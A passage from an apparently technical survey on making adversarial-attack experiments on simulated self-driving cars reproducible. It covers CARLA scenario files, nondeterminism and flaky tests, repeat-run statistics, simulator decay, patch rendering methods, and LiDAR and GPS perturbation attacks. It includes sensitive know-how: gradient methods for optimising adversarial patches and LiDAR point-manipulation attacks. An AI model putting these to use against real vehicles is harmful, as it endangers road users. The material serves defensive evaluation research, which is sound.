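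## Specifying a scenario so that others can repeat the run

A published driving agent comes with its weights and settings, but the researcher still has to choose the road, the traffic, the weather and the place where the attack appears. Any of these can determine whether the attack works. A group that wants to check someone else's result therefore needs a scenario file that specifies them all.

### What the file has to fix

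The invented example below describes a test of an adversarial patch on a stop sign. Its synchronous mode and time step follow CARLA's *Traffic manager*, a tutorial on simulated traffic.

```
simulator      CARLA 0.9.15, Linux package, checksum 7c1e...
agent          code version 3f9a..., weights checksum b20d...
map            Town07
ego vehicle    vehicle.lincoln.mkz_2017, x 61.5, y -3.2, heading 90°, speed 0
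route          three points, in route.csv
traffic        8 vehicles, models and starting points in traffic.csv
pedestrians    none
weather        cloud 10%, rain 0%, fog 0%, wet road 0%
sun            45° above the horizon, direction 220°
camera         1.5 m forward, 2.4 m up, level; 800 x 600 pixels; 90° view
mode           synchronous
time step      0.05 s, with up to 10 physics substeps of 0.01 s
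seeds          traffic manager 11, scenario script 12, agent 13
attack         sign_patch.png, checksum e55a..., 0.40 m wide, centre of sign
control run    same file without the patch
end of run     car passes the stop line, or 60 s
hardware       processor, graphics card and driver version
```

An omission does most harm when the run still works, because the simulator fills the gap with a default and nobody notices. The camera is a good example. A sign of width $S$ at distance $d$ covers about

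$$\frac{W S}{2d\tan(\alpha/2)}$$

pixels in an image $W$ pixels wide with a field of view $\alpha$. With the camera in the example, a sign 0.75 metres wide covers 15 pixels from 20 metres away. A camera with twice the resolution would give the detector 30 pixels to work with, and the patch would look quite different to it.

The Carnegie Mellon patches stopped TCP only when they accounted for CARLA's lighting. If a scenario file leaves out the sun's position, an attack that succeeded in the original run could easily fail when others repeat it.

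The time step matters even to software that never reads it, because many trackers count frames rather than seconds. A tracker that tolerates 60 missed frames keeps track of a hidden sign for two seconds at 30 frames per second, but for three seconds if the simulator produces one image per 0.05-second step. The longer retention makes the same attack look weaker.

Researchers should save the actual starting positions of vehicles and pedestrians with the results, not just the number of vehicles, because the scenario file shows only what the script requested. CARLA can fail to place some of the requested vehicles and pedestrians, for instance when two starting points are too close together. According to *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables* (2025), a study of software testing that used CARLA as an example, the simulator does not record how many it placed.

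### Why a seed is not enough

A seed is a number that makes a program repeat the same random choices each time it runs. CARLA's traffic manager, the module that drives the other vehicles, has had a deterministic mode with its own seed since version 0.9.11. That seed covers only the traffic manager, so a script that picks starting points at random needs another, and the driving agent may need a third.

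Setting a random seed also does not control timing. CARLA's release note for version 0.9.11 (2020) states that deterministic traffic is impossible in asynchronous mode, which is CARLA's default. In this mode, the server advances the simulation as fast as it can, without waiting for the agent. Suppose an agent needs 0.1 seconds to process an image on one computer and 0.2 seconds on another, and the simulation keeps pace with real time. At 30 mph, the car travels 1.3 metres before the agent reacts on the first computer and 2.7 metres on the second. The same attack could therefore end in a near miss on the first computer and a collision on the second.

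In synchronous mode, the server computes one step and then waits for a signal from the client before computing the next. This makes the run much easier to repeat, but it also makes slow agents look better than they would in a real car, where traffic keeps moving while the agent computes.

The length of the step needs fixing separately. By default, each step covers as much simulated time as the server needed to compute it, so a busy computer takes longer steps. CARLA's *Synchrony and time-step*, a page of its documentation, explains that physics calculations need very short intervals, ideally below 0.01 seconds. The simulator therefore divides each step into substeps, and the settings have to satisfy

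$$\Delta t \le n\,\delta$$

where $\Delta t$ is the time step, $n$ the maximum number of substeps and $\delta$ their maximum length. The defaults are 10 substeps of 0.01 seconds, so a step longer than 0.1 seconds leaves the physics behind the clock.

The same page gives further conditions for repeatable physics and collisions. The researcher has to switch on synchronous mode before loading the world, reload the world before every repetition, and send commands in batches, because an overloaded server can lose single commands. It is easy to skip the reload by writing a script that loads the map once and then loops through 20 runs, but then leftovers from one run, such as the phase of a traffic light, can affect the next. Camera images usually arrive a couple of frames late, so an agent that doesn't wait for the right one may combine an image with a speed reading from a different moment.

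Even a script that meets all these conditions does not control everything inside the computer. A game engine divides its work among several processor cores and the graphics card, and the operating system decides which task runs when. The order can change the result of a calculation, because computers round at each step. In standard double precision, $(0.1+0.2)+0.3$ gives 0.6000000000000001, while $0.1+(0.2+0.3)$ gives 0.6.

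Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021) point out in *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* that rounding is not random. The same program on the same hardware makes the same error every time if it does the sums in the same order. Differences appear when the order changes, which can happen with another compiler setting, with parallel tasks or when a calculation moves to a graphics card. A change in the sixteenth digit is harmless on its own, but in a closed loop it can shift a car slightly, which changes a few pixels and then the next steering command.

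### How much repeated runs differ

Chance and colleagues measured the drift in CARLA 0.9.6. They sent cars and pedestrians along fixed paths at a T-junction, in synchronous mode with a step of 0.05 seconds, and repeated each of six tests 1,000 times. For each moment of a test, they calculated the standard deviation of every road user's position across the runs, and reported the largest value. They considered 1 centimetre acceptable, since a larger error could make it hard to tell a collision from a near miss.

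In tests without cars, pedestrians followed practically identical paths every time. Tests with cars were less repeatable, and the largest deviation, 59 centimetres, came after a car hit a pedestrian. A second car that was not involved in the collision also began to drift about five seconds later. When the researchers ignored everything after a collision and kept the load on the processor and graphics card to 75% or less, every deviation stayed below 1 centimetre. Anyone studying attacks in such a simulator can therefore trust the first collision of a run more than any that follow, and should avoid running other heavy jobs on the same computer. Giving the simulator a higher priority than other programs reduced the effect of a heavy load but did not remove it.

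In an early trial, 997 of 1,000 runs matched almost perfectly and three deviated by more than about 10 centimetres. A researcher who stopped after ten runs would have had a 97% chance of seeing no deviation that large ($0.997^{10}\approx 0.97$).

These tests contained no driving agent, and the simulator has changed since. corkyw10 (2021) announced in *CARLA 0.9.12 Release* that collisions were now fully deterministic under the documented conditions. Later studies that put an agent in the loop still found large differences, although they measured outcomes rather than distances.

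In *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023) generated random driving tests and ran each one ten times. "Flaky" is a software testing term for a test that passes on some runs and fails on others with nothing changed. The table shows the share of flaky tests for four driving programs, the first three in CARLA and the last in BeamNG, another simulator. Each figure comes from 1,000 tests, except those for Transfuser, which come from 100.

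| Driving program | Staying in lane | Distance from vehicles | Distance from kerb and objects | Reaching the destination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA's built-in driver | 6.0% | 6.6% | 16.3% | 4.0% |
| Pylot (modular) | 1.2% | 6.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Transfuser (end-to-end) | 40% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| BeamNG's built-in driver | 66.9% | 74.4% | 32.8% | 22.7% |

The driving program seems to matter about as much as the simulator. In a fifth set-up, BeamNG's driver only had to follow an empty single-lane road, and just 1% of the tests were flaky.

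Deleting absurd runs is unlikely to fix most flaky tests, because physically impossible runs seem to be rare. Amini and colleagues watched videos of 40 flaky CARLA tests and found only one with such a run, in which the streets disappeared from under the car. Most of the Pylot runs looked like ordinary driving. In five of the 20 Pylot tests, the car sometimes failed to move off after a red light turned green, and in three others it sometimes stopped for no apparent reason. A patch meant to stop the car could have looked successful in a single run if a researcher had placed it at one of those spots.

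Flakiness also distorts automatic searches for dangerous situations. In tests of Pylot's distance from other vehicles, a search that ran each test once found 19 failures, while one that ran each test ten times and kept the worst result found 66. Programs that look for the strongest attack also try many candidates and keep the most harmful. Some attacks will be selected because of a lucky run, so the researcher needs to test the chosen attack in fresh runs before reporting its success rate.

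The most recent evidence comes from *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, by Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin at the University of Sheffield. They ran 220 short Bench2Drive scenarios ten times each in CARLA 0.9.15, using TransFuser++, a strong end-to-end agent. In 96 of the scenarios (43.6%), the number of infractions of at least one type changed between runs. The group's earlier workshop paper, *Empirically evaluating flaky tests for autonomous driving systems in simulated environments* (2025), reported a share of over 31%.

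In one motorway scenario, a car on the right cuts into the agent's lane. On one run, the car accelerated ahead of the agent before cutting in, and the crash forced the agent to stop and fail the test. On another, the car stayed slightly behind, and the agent recovered from a lighter collision and finished the route. Every Bench2Drive scenario is built around a hazard of this kind, so the benchmark's share of flaky tests is probably higher than it would be on uneventful roads.

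In the study, the similarity between two runs of the same scenario fell below 10% after 12 simulated seconds, which sounds worse than it is. The researchers calculated this score by multiplying the similarities of every observation and every action up to that point, which makes 480 numbers at 20 steps per second. Two runs that matched 99.5% at each comparison would score about 9%, because $0.995^{480}\approx 0.09$.

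In 217 of the 220 scenarios, the runs diverged within the first three observations, which suggests that the variation comes from how CARLA sets up a scenario. It may be related to a problem described in CARLA's documentation, that timestamps can differ if the world isn't synchronous from the start. If so, a careful start-up routine could remove much of the variation.

Collisions with other vehicles and instances of driving too slowly for the traffic varied most, while the number of stop signs run did not vary. That is mildly encouraging for research on altered signs, but none of these runs included an attack, and a patch that barely defeats the tracker might be far more sensitive to small differences.

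The Sheffield group also tested MetaDrive, a lighter simulator, and found only 3 flaky scenarios in 1,000. The agent in that test used simulated laser distances instead of camera images, so the result doesn't show how repeatable a test of a printed patch would be.

An attack study can mislead if it compares only one clean run with one attacked run. Suppose a car crashes in 30% of runs at a junction whether or not the adversarial patch is there. The chance that the clean run goes well and the attacked run ends in a crash is $0.7\times 0.3 = 21\%$, so about one useless patch in five would appear to cause a collision.

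### How many repeats are enough

If an attack succeeds with probability $p$ on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of $n$ successes in $n$ runs is $p^n$. The lowest success rate compatible with such a streak at 95% confidence is the one that would produce it 5% of the time:

$$p^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 0.05^{1/n}$$

Three successes in three runs are therefore compatible with a true success rate as low as 37%. Ten successes in ten runs raise this lower limit to 74%, and 20 in 20 raise it to 86%. Showing that an attack works more than 95% of the time would take 59 successes in a row.

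The same reasoning applies to attacks that fail in every run. A single pedestrian in the camellia T-shirt did not stop the SimLingo agent in any of ten runs, but a true success rate of up to 26% could produce that result.

These figures hold only if the runs are independent. In a deterministic simulator, 20 runs of one scenario file are copies of a single run. If the attack succeeds every time, the formula gives a lower limit of 86%, but the researcher has seen only one success in one trial, for which the limit is 5%. The extra runs are a useful check that the simulator repeats itself, but they provide no further evidence about the attack. A nearly deterministic simulator has almost the same problem, since repeating a file 20 times adds very little evidence when 997 of 1,000 runs are practically identical.

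Wong and colleagues ran their stopping attack on TCP three times at one spot, and it succeeded each time. If the runs were independent, the attack's true success rate there could be as low as 37%, but if CARLA reproduced the same run each time, the three successes amount to a single observation.

To show how often an attack succeeds across a range of conditions, a researcher has to vary something that could plausibly change the outcome, such as the car's starting position or the traffic seed, and report what varied. If 20 runs differ only through timing inside the computer, their success rate applies only to one approach to one junction, even if the runs are statistically independent.

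Osikowicz and colleagues recommend a check before the main experiment that runs at least 30 scenarios ten times each. At five minutes per run, this takes at least 25 hours. Chance and colleagues suggest increasing the number of runs tenfold at a time and tracking the largest deviation, because an average would hide a rare bad run. Both checks take computing time that a small group may not have. A group that can do only a few runs can still report the number of runs and the confidence limit alongside the success rate.

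### Repeating, reproducing and replicating

Repeating a run means using the same files on the same machine. The researcher can reasonably require the car to follow the same path each time, either exactly or within a stated tolerance such as 1 centimetre. If repeated runs differ by more than that, the attack is not the only difference between a clean run and an attacked one. CARLA can also record a run and replay it so that others can see what happened. But the replayed car follows its recorded path, so the replay cannot show how the agent would have reacted to a different patch.

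To reproduce a result, another laboratory runs the same files and software on its own computers. Its processor, graphics card and driver will usually differ, as will the order of some calculations, so the two laboratories should compare success rates rather than expect identical paths. If an attack worked in nine runs out of ten in one laboratory and seven out of ten in the other, the difference could easily be chance (Fisher's exact test gives $p\approx 0.58$).

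The same scenario file can produce different images on different operating systems. Phute, Greenhalgh and colleagues (2026) report that in *ALLUDE*, a system for testing attacks in Unreal Engine, Windows automatically adjusts the brightness of saved images for display, while Linux servers without a screen save the raw values. A grey surface saved as 124 on a scale of 0 to 255 under Windows would be saved as 51 on such a server, so a detector would receive a much darker patch. *ALLUDE* includes a configuration that makes both systems use the same encoding.

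Replicating a finding means testing the same claim in a different simulator. The original scenario file cannot be reused, because the new simulator has different maps, cars and lighting. The agent often cannot be reused either. Osikowicz and colleagues could not run TransFuser++ in MetaDrive without substantial changes, since the two simulators use different sensor models and data formats. The replicating group therefore has to decide what the original claim was. It can test whether patches of a certain kind can stop camera-based agents, but not whether one particular patch stops TCP at a particular spot in Town 2.

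A successful replication in a second simulator makes it less likely that the result came from a quirk of one graphics engine. A failure is harder to interpret, because the rendering, the vehicle physics and the agent may all have changed together. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) describes a framework called digital siblings, which generates tests in two simulators and prioritises those with the same outcome in both, because they should be less likely to be flaky. Agreement does not prove realism, since two simulators can simplify light or tyres in the same way.

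### When the software stops working

A complete scenario file is useless without a working simulator. PASS depended on the SVL simulator, which LG Electronics developed. LG announced on the project's page that it had suspended active development of SVL as of 1 January 2022, the year the PASS papers appeared, and that it would release no new versions or bug fixes.

SVL's source code stayed online, but that did not keep the simulator usable, because the last release, 2021.3, depends on a web service called WISE to download maps and cars and to launch simulations. LG promised to make a reasonable effort to keep the service running until at least 30 June 2022, and had no plans to publish the service's code. A laboratory with the PASS code, the scenario files and its own copy of SVL could still be unable to start a run.

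Volunteers built a replacement, *SORA SVL*, which imitates the web service on the user's own computer and lets the simulator connect to it. Users have to download the maps and vehicles separately from a Google Drive folder, one map at a time, and sometimes remove a file extension that Google adds. *SORA SVL* therefore depends on whoever maintains that folder. The project's planned features included uploading and creating sensor configurations, which an attack study would often need.

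The CARLA Leaderboard lost its records when it moved to the competition website EvalAI in 2025, but the code and weights for the agents that Wong and colleagues attacked still exist. A group that installs TCP today can no longer check its installation against the official score and has to rely on figures in published papers.

CARLA is still under development, so an old scenario may not run the same way in a newer release. Version 0.9.12 renamed several cars, so that `vehicle.lincoln.mkz2017` became `vehicle.lincoln.mkz_2017`. A scenario file with the earlier name produces an obvious error, but other changes in the same release are easier to miss. According to corkyw10, the developers made a different town the default map, added dirt to the outside of vehicles and increased the spacing between the traffic manager's stored map points from 0.1 to 5 metres. An old script could run without an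 error and still produce different traffic around a car with a different surface.

Older versions become harder to install as the software they depend on changes. The downloadable client for 0.9.12 supported Python 2.7, 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8, all of which are no longer officially supported. Wong and colleagues used the older 0.9.10 because the first version of the leaderboard required it.

A container can slow this decay by packaging a program with the libraries and settings it needs, so that another group doesn't have to rebuild them. Containers preserve the Python version and the agent's code well, but they don't include the graphics card and normally use the host computer's graphics driver, so the images and timing can still change. A container that downloads a map when it starts also fails once that map is no longer available.

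Archived builds address that last weakness. The archive should hold the compiled simulator, the maps, the agent's weights and the attack images, with a checksum for each file. PCLA's agent archive already does this for trained weights. A group can test its own archive by trying to run the scenario on a clean computer with no internet connection. SVL would have failed that test in 2021, when its developers could still have acted on the result. Archives take a lot of storage, and licences may limit who can share them. An old build may eventually stop working on new graphics hardware.

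The third remedy is to release the simulated objects separately from the simulator. CARLA's cars, signs and towns depend on the version of Unreal Engine they were prepared for. Phute and colleagues converted many of them to Unreal Engine 5.7 and published the collection, so researchers can use them without installing CARLA. The objects stay available, but the newer engine renders their lighting and materials differently, and the collection doesn't include CARLA's traffic manager or driving interface. A test with the converted stop sign is therefore closer to a replication than to a reproduction. A group that still has the old build can render the same clean and attacked sign in both engines and measure how far the detector's output changes before relying on the newer engine.

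## Inserting the attack into simulated cameras, LiDAR and position signals

A scenario file can specify the exact image of an adversarial patch without specifying how that image reaches the car's camera. A researcher can paste the patch onto each finished frame or have the simulator draw it as part of the street, and a detector may react quite differently to the two methods. Tests of attacks on LiDAR and satellite positioning have a related problem because they usually edit the data directly, which allows changes that nobody at the roadside could make.

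### Pasting the patch or rendering it

The simplest method is to paste the patch into the camera image. After the simulator draws the street, a program calculates where the patch belongs and overwrites those pixels. In *Synthetic Dataset Generation for Adversarial Machine Learning Research*, Liu, Singh and colleagues (2022) placed patches in the same CARLA street scene in three ways. The pasted patch is in a shaded part of the pavement, but no shadow falls on it.

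Colour correction improves on this. The researcher first places a plain green rectangle in the scene and measures how the simulator's lighting changes its colour. A program then applies a similar change to the patch before pasting it. In the Intel and MITRE comparison, the corrected patch roughly matches the light around it, but its edges and surface still look artificial. The method also works only for flat patches, so it can't wrap a pattern around a car. Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2023) built *REAP*, a benchmark of road signs, on the same principle, adjusting each patch for the sign's angle, position and lighting. They warn that earlier digital tests, which ignored these factors, may have been misleading.

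Both kinds of pasting also depend on finding the right pixels in every frame. Phute and colleagues point out in *ALLUDE* that an error of a couple of pixels can make the patch look very different from one frame to the next. In an 800-pixel-wide image with a 90° field of view, a patch 0.4 metres wide covers only 8 pixels from 20 metres away. A two-pixel error shifts the pattern by a quarter of its width, whereas a printed patch would stay in place on its sign.

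According to Phute and colleagues, the jumps make attacks look stronger and defences weaker than they are. They don't measure the effect, and its direction seems less certain than they suggest. A misplaced patch might fool a detector that a steady one would not, but it might also lose the alignment it needs to work. Either way, the test no longer shows how one fixed patch affects the detector as a car approaches it.

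In the third method, the simulator itself draws the patch. Liu and colleagues again start with a green rectangle, but they replace its texture inside CARLA while the simulation is running. The engine then renders the patch with the same shadows, lighting and reflections as everything else, and a passing car blocks it from view as it would any other object. A texture can wrap around any object, so they also tested a ShapeShifter pattern on a simulated Tesla Model 3, which the vision model labelled an orange.

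Liu and colleagues make the comparison only with pictures and leave a large study of how well each kind of patch works to future research. The pictures show that pasted patches look wrong, but not how much this changes a detector's results.

### The Intel and MITRE tool

The same paper describes a two-part tool for collecting labelled data in CARLA. The data saver reads a configuration file, sets up the scene and records the sensor data. The annotator uses CARLA's ground truth to label each object's outline and track the object from frame to frame.

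The published example records two pedestrians walking past each other in one of CARLA's towns. The file gives their starting points, destinations and speeds (1.4 and 2.0 metres per second), along with the weather, the sun's position, a rate of 30 frames per second and a seed. Three sensors record 300 frames from the same position: an ordinary camera, a depth sensor and a sensor that labels the object at each pixel. Real sensors can't share a position, so their data rarely line up this well. The alignment lets a researcher check whether a pattern that fools the camera leaves any trace in the depth image.

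Sensors can also be attached to a vehicle or pedestrian, move along a line, rotate or shake. The researchers used these options to test a defence that removes a patch by blanking out the static background. The defence worked with a fixed camera but largely failed when they added slight camera movement, which required only a small change to the configuration file. They also used the tool to improve an attack on a tracking model. A patch optimised on a single video of a pedestrian was too specific to that video, and patches optimised on five and then ten videos worked progressively better.

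Liu and colleagues suggest that researchers could share these files instead of large image archives, and anyone could then rebuild the dataset. The example would not quite guarantee this, because it doesn't state the CARLA version and requests a pedestrian of any type. A version with different pedestrians could produce different people from the same seed. In the weather comparison, the rainy file also raises the sun from 10° to 15° above the horizon, so a difference between the sunny and rainy images is not due to rain alone.

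### Optimising a patch that the engine draws

Rendering a patch realistically doesn't make it effective. An attacker who knows a detector's weights improves a patch in small steps, and each step requires a gradient, which gives the direction in which to change every pixel of the patch. If $T$ is the texture, $I$ the camera image and $L$ a score that falls as the attack gets closer to its goal, the gradient has two factors:

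$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial T}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial I}\,\frac{\partial I}{\partial T}$$

The first factor is how the score changes with the camera image, which standard neural-network software can calculate. The second is how the camera image changes with the texture, which has to come from the renderer. CARLA runs on Unreal Engine, which is not differentiable, meaning that it produces the image but no gradient.

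With a pasted patch, the second factor is simple geometry. Many groups have therefore optimised their patches on pasted images and put them into the simulator only afterwards, if at all. Xu, Szyller and colleagues measured how much less effective this makes the patches in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024). They took their setup from GARD, a US defence research programme on deceptive attacks, but rendered the patches in CARLA, whereas the GARD evaluation had scored only pasted ones.

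Their solution uses two renderers at once. Let $c(T)$ be the image from CARLA and $r(T)$ an image from a simple renderer that does supply gradients. The detector receives

$$g(T)=r(T)+\operatorname{sg}\left[c(T)-r(T)\right]$$

where $\operatorname{sg}$ tells the software to treat the bracket as a constant when it calculates the gradient. The two $r(T)$ terms cancel out, so the detector sees exactly what CARLA drew. The gradient, however, comes from $r$ alone.

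Suppose a shadow halves the brightness of the patch, so that a texture value of 200 reaches the camera as 100. An attacker who optimises the patch on pasted images gives the detector a value of 200. With the combined method, the detector receives the correct value of 100, but the gradient is twice as large as it should be. This is because the method assumes that one extra unit of brightness in the texture adds one unit to the image, when it adds only half a unit. The gradient's direction is still right, and the attack algorithms in question depend mainly on direction. The approximation breaks down if the sun has already turned a pixel pure white, because brightening the texture then has no effect on the image.

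Xu and colleagues tested a Faster R-CNN detector for vehicles and pedestrians on 20 CARLA scenes. They scored it by mean average precision (mAP@50), which counts a detected box as correct when it overlaps the true one by at least half. CARLA rendered the patch in every row of the table. The limits are the largest permitted changes to a colour value on a scale of 0 to 255.

| Patch | mAP@50 |
|---|---|
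| Plain green rectangle | 44.74% |
| Ordinary picture | 43.29% |
| Optimised without CARLA's images, no limit | 38.73% |
| Optimised with CARLA's images, limit 2 | 33.20% |
| Optimised with CARLA's images, limit 4 | 17.12% |
| Optimised with CARLA's images, limit 8 | 4.22% |
| Optimised with CARLA's images, no limit | 0% |

A patch optimised without CARLA's images barely affected the detector, even with no limit on its colours, while a change too small for people to notice did more damage when it was optimised with them. An attack that fails in a simulator may therefore have failed because of how the researchers optimised it rather than because the detector is robust.

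The detector still found some of the vehicles and pedestrians despite the score of 0%. The strongest patches made it report many nonexistent objects, with such high confidence that they outranked the real ones. Compared with the ordinary picture, these patches raised the number of false detections from 15 to 157 and the number of missed objects from 306 to 476. The scenes were still images, and the researchers left patches that survive changes in the surroundings to future work.

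The same method also works with a printer and a camera in place of CARLA. The group printed six pictures, photographed them and fed the photographs back into the optimisation. With a limit of 4, three of the six printed pictures were correctly classified after an ordinary iterative attack, and none were after the version that used the photographs.

### Pairing Unreal Engine with Mitsuba

The renderer in that study only changed the perspective of flat rectangles. Simulating a painted car requires a differentiable renderer, one that supplies gradients, that can also handle curved surfaces. *RenderBender* (2025) surveys attacks that use differentiable rendering and covers newer methods such as Gaussian splatting, which can produce detailed models of objects and scenes. But these renderers generally lack the moving traffic and complex weather of a driving simulator.

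*UNDREAM* (Phute, Hull and colleagues, 2025) connects Unreal Engine 5 to Mitsuba, an established differentiable renderer. Its software, UnDREAM, reads the position and orientation of the camera and the target object in every frame, then builds a matching scene in Mitsuba. It has to convert the coordinates because the two programs differ in which axis points up and whether the axes are left- or right-handed. A conversion error would put the object in the wrong place, so the researcher can render it in plain white to check that the two views match.

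The attack then repeats a cycle:

1. Unreal Engine renders the frames with the current texture.
2. The detector processes these images, and the software calculates the attack's score and its gradient with respect to the image.
3. Mitsuba converts this into a gradient for the texture, and the attack algorithm updates the texture.
4. Unreal Engine loads the new texture, and the cycle starts again.

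The detector thus responds to Unreal's lighting, much as in Xu and colleagues' method, but the object can have any shape. The researchers demonstrated this by optimising patterns for a sphere, a bin, a car and an umbrella. Only the parts of an object that the camera could see changed much, so a pattern optimised from the front is a poor guide to how a car looks from behind.

In the study, detection mAP fell from 100 to 45.3 when the standard attack could change each colour value by up to 50, and to 14.3 when it had no limit. These results show that the connection works, but the study tested only one detector and made no comparison with textures optimised outside the engine, so it does not show how much the connection improves an attack.

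ALLUDE, which largely the same group released in July 2026, extends this to Linux servers and a newer version of Unreal Engine. Unreal Engine, Mitsuba and the neural-network software need conflicting versions of the same libraries, so ALLUDE runs two separate programs. One controls Unreal Engine, while the other calculates gradients and updates the texture. The second program restarts at each iteration so that nothing is left over from the previous one.

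The supplement to the ALLUDE paper describes how, in each iteration, the software renders the frames in Mitsuba and calculates the detector's loss on those images. Unreal Engine receives the updated texture, but its images aren't used to calculate the loss. Fog or shadows that exist only in Unreal therefore can't affect how the texture is optimised, which brings ALLUDE closer to the older practice of optimising on an approximation and rendering afterwards. Mitsuba is a far better approximation than a flat pasted patch, so the drop in attack strength is probably smaller than in the CARLA test with rectangles. A researcher could measure the drop by running the detector on the same texture in both renderers.

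A texture can also display incorrectly when it is moved between models of the same car. Each model has a UV map, which assigns every point on its surface to a place in a flat image. Phute and colleagues wanted to test three published camouflage patterns on CARLA's Audi e-tron, but the patterns were made for a copy of the car with the same 23,145 faces and a different UV map. CARLA's map repeats the same image on the left and right sides of the car, while the published patterns differ between the two, so they would have appeared mirrored or scrambled. The group had to transfer the original map to CARLA's model before testing, because the distortion could have made a working attack appear to fail.

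An attack's apparent strength also depends on how much of the object it may cover. ALLUDE confines the pattern to the face of a stop sign and to a pedestrian's clothes. On the other eight objects in its main experiment, including a traffic light and a bus, the pattern covers the whole texture, which someone with a printed sticker could not do. Any difference in results between the stop sign and the bus may therefore partly reflect how much of each object the attack was allowed to change.

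### When the patch ignores the sun

The lighting problem affected the driving tests of stopping attacks in the Carnegie Mellon study. Wong and colleagues optimised their patches on recorded camera images, using geometry to place each patch at the right size and angle. When CARLA rendered the patches, the simulator's daytime lighting bleached their colours.

The group first tried to model how CARLA's lighting changed each colour, then turned off the lighting on the patch instead. They gave it Unreal Engine's "Unlit" material, which displays its own colours regardless of sun and shadow. Small differences remained, so they also varied the brightness, contrast and saturation of each pixel during optimisation and added noise to imitate the camera's blur. An optimised patch made without these adjustments failed, but one made with them stopped TCP.

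If the researchers had stopped after the patch failed, they might have wrongly reported that TCP resists stopping attacks. The patch failed because its colours had changed before reaching the camera.

The study assumes an attacker who prints the patch, but the successful patch was rendered unlit. Printed paper gets darker in the shade and paler in direct sun, while an unlit patch stays equally bright in both, more like an illuminated screen. The stopped cars are therefore good evidence that the agents are vulnerable if the intended colours reach the camera, but much weaker evidence that a printed sheet could deliver those colours, even in CARLA. Because "rendered in the simulator" can describe very different tests, a scenario file should specify the patch's material as well as its image.

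### Moving, removing and adding LiDAR points

A LiDAR sensor produces a point cloud, a list of the 3D coordinates where its laser beams hit something. A detector looks for groups of points shaped like cars or people. *Integrated Simulation Framework for Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (Anagnostopoulos, Kapsali and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework that combines CARLA with two other simulators. One configuration file describes the scene, the sensors and the attack. All of the framework's LiDAR attacks are digital, altering CARLA's point clouds before a detector receives them.

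The first attack moves existing points. If $\mathbf p_i$ is a point and $\boldsymbol\delta_i$ its displacement, the attack minimises

$$-L_{\text{det}}+\lambda\sum_i\left\lVert\boldsymbol\delta_i\right\rVert^2$$

Here $L_{\text{det}}$ measures the detector's error, so the first term rewards mistakes. The second penalises large movements, and $\lambda$ balances them. The software takes 40 small steps and, after each one, pulls back any point that has moved further than a fixed limit $\epsilon$ (10 centimetres in the main test).

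The removal attack gives each point a score for its influence on the detector:

$$s_i=\left\lVert\frac{\partial L_{\text{det}}}{\partial \mathbf p_i}\right\rVert$$

The software deletes the highest-scoring points over ten rounds and recalculates the scores as it goes, because each deletion changes how important the remaining points are. In the main test, it removes 1% of the point cloud.

To add points, the software creates 300 new ones at the places with the highest scores, then shifts them (by up to 50 centimetres in the main test) to increase the detector's error. It also limits the Chamfer distance, the average distance from each point in one cloud to its nearest neighbour in the other. A small value means the two clouds look alike.

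Anagnostopoulos and colleagues recorded 3,000 sweeps of a 64-channel LiDAR, or five minutes of driving, in CARLA's Town 6 and attacked a detector called SECOND. They report its mAP after each attack as a percentage of its mAP on the clean data.

| Attack | Mild setting | Medium setting | Strong setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move points | 1 cm: 98.8% | 5 cm: 89.1% | 10 cm: 73.2% |
| Remove points | 0.1% of points: 97.4% | 1%: 91.8% | 1.5%: 88.8% |
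| Add 300 points | 0.1 m shift: 95.2% | 0.5 m: 78.5% | 1 m: 77.1% |

The paper gives no absolute scores, which makes the damage hard to judge. If a detector kept 73.2% of its original mAP, a score of 90 would fall to about 66, while a score of 40, already poor before the attack, would fall to about 29.

The researchers conclude that moving existing points harms the detector more than adding new ones. The test doesn't settle this, because the first attack could move every point in the cloud while the second could add only 300. Some of the loss at 10 centimetres may also come from noise that would impair any detector, and the researchers did not check for this by moving the points at random by the same distance.

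### Whether a real attacker could change the points

An attacker beside the road can't edit a list of coordinates. One possible method is to fire laser pulses at the sensor so that it measures a false distance. The sensor calculates distance from the time a pulse takes to return, so shifting a point by $\Delta d$ requires a change in timing of

$$\Delta t=\frac{2\,\Delta d}{c}$$

where $c$ is the speed of light. For 10 centimetres, that is about 0.7 billionths of a second. The attack in software makes a separate adjustment of this kind to a large number of points in a single sweep.

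Direction is a further obstacle. A false return changes the distance measured along a beam, but the beam still points the same way. If $\mathbf u_i$ is its direction and $r_i$ the true distance, the attacker can produce only points of the form

$$\mathbf p_i'=(r_i+\Delta r_i)\,\mathbf u_i$$

The software can also move a point sideways or upwards, into a gap between beams where the sensor would never report anything.

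The added points pose a similar difficulty because the attack keeps every original point and puts the new ones close to them. On a sensor that records one return per pulse, a false return would replace the real one. Some sensors record more than one return per pulse, so some added points may still be possible, but a realistic test would have to model the particular sensor.

Timing may be the hardest part. The software calculates the changes from a finished sweep and the true positions of the vehicles in it. At ten sweeps per second, an outside attacker would have to predict the next point cloud and aim at chosen points before the sensor measured them. An attacker could perhaps block or absorb the beams over a whole area, but removing only the most influential 1% of points would require the same advance knowledge.

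An attacker who already controls the car's computer could make all of these changes, but would have simpler options. The results are therefore best read as a measure of how sensitive SECOND is to small input errors, and they give little indication of what a roadside attacker could achieve.

A real attack could also be stronger than the one in the study. The study keeps its changes small so that the altered point cloud resembles the original, but a real attacker does not need that resemblance because nobody in the car looks at the point cloud. The attacker could place a large, oddly shaped object on the road and change far more than 300 points. A simulator can test this properly if the researcher puts the object in the scene and lets the simulated LiDAR scan it. The beams then hit the object only where they could in reality, and the object hides whatever is behind it.

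Placing the object in the scene also keeps the sensors consistent, because the camera, radar and LiDAR all record it. Forged LiDAR points appear only in the LiDAR data, and a driving system that compares its sensors might notice the disagreement. A test of LiDAR alone could therefore overstate the danger of the forgery.

### False positions and false messages

Software can imitate an attack on satellite positioning quite easily, because the signal ends up as a few numbers. The framework of Anagnostopoulos and colleagues offers two versions. One adds a constant random error within a chosen limit:

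$$\mathbf x'=\mathbf x+\boldsymbol\delta,\qquad \delta_i\in[-\Delta_i,\Delta_i]$$

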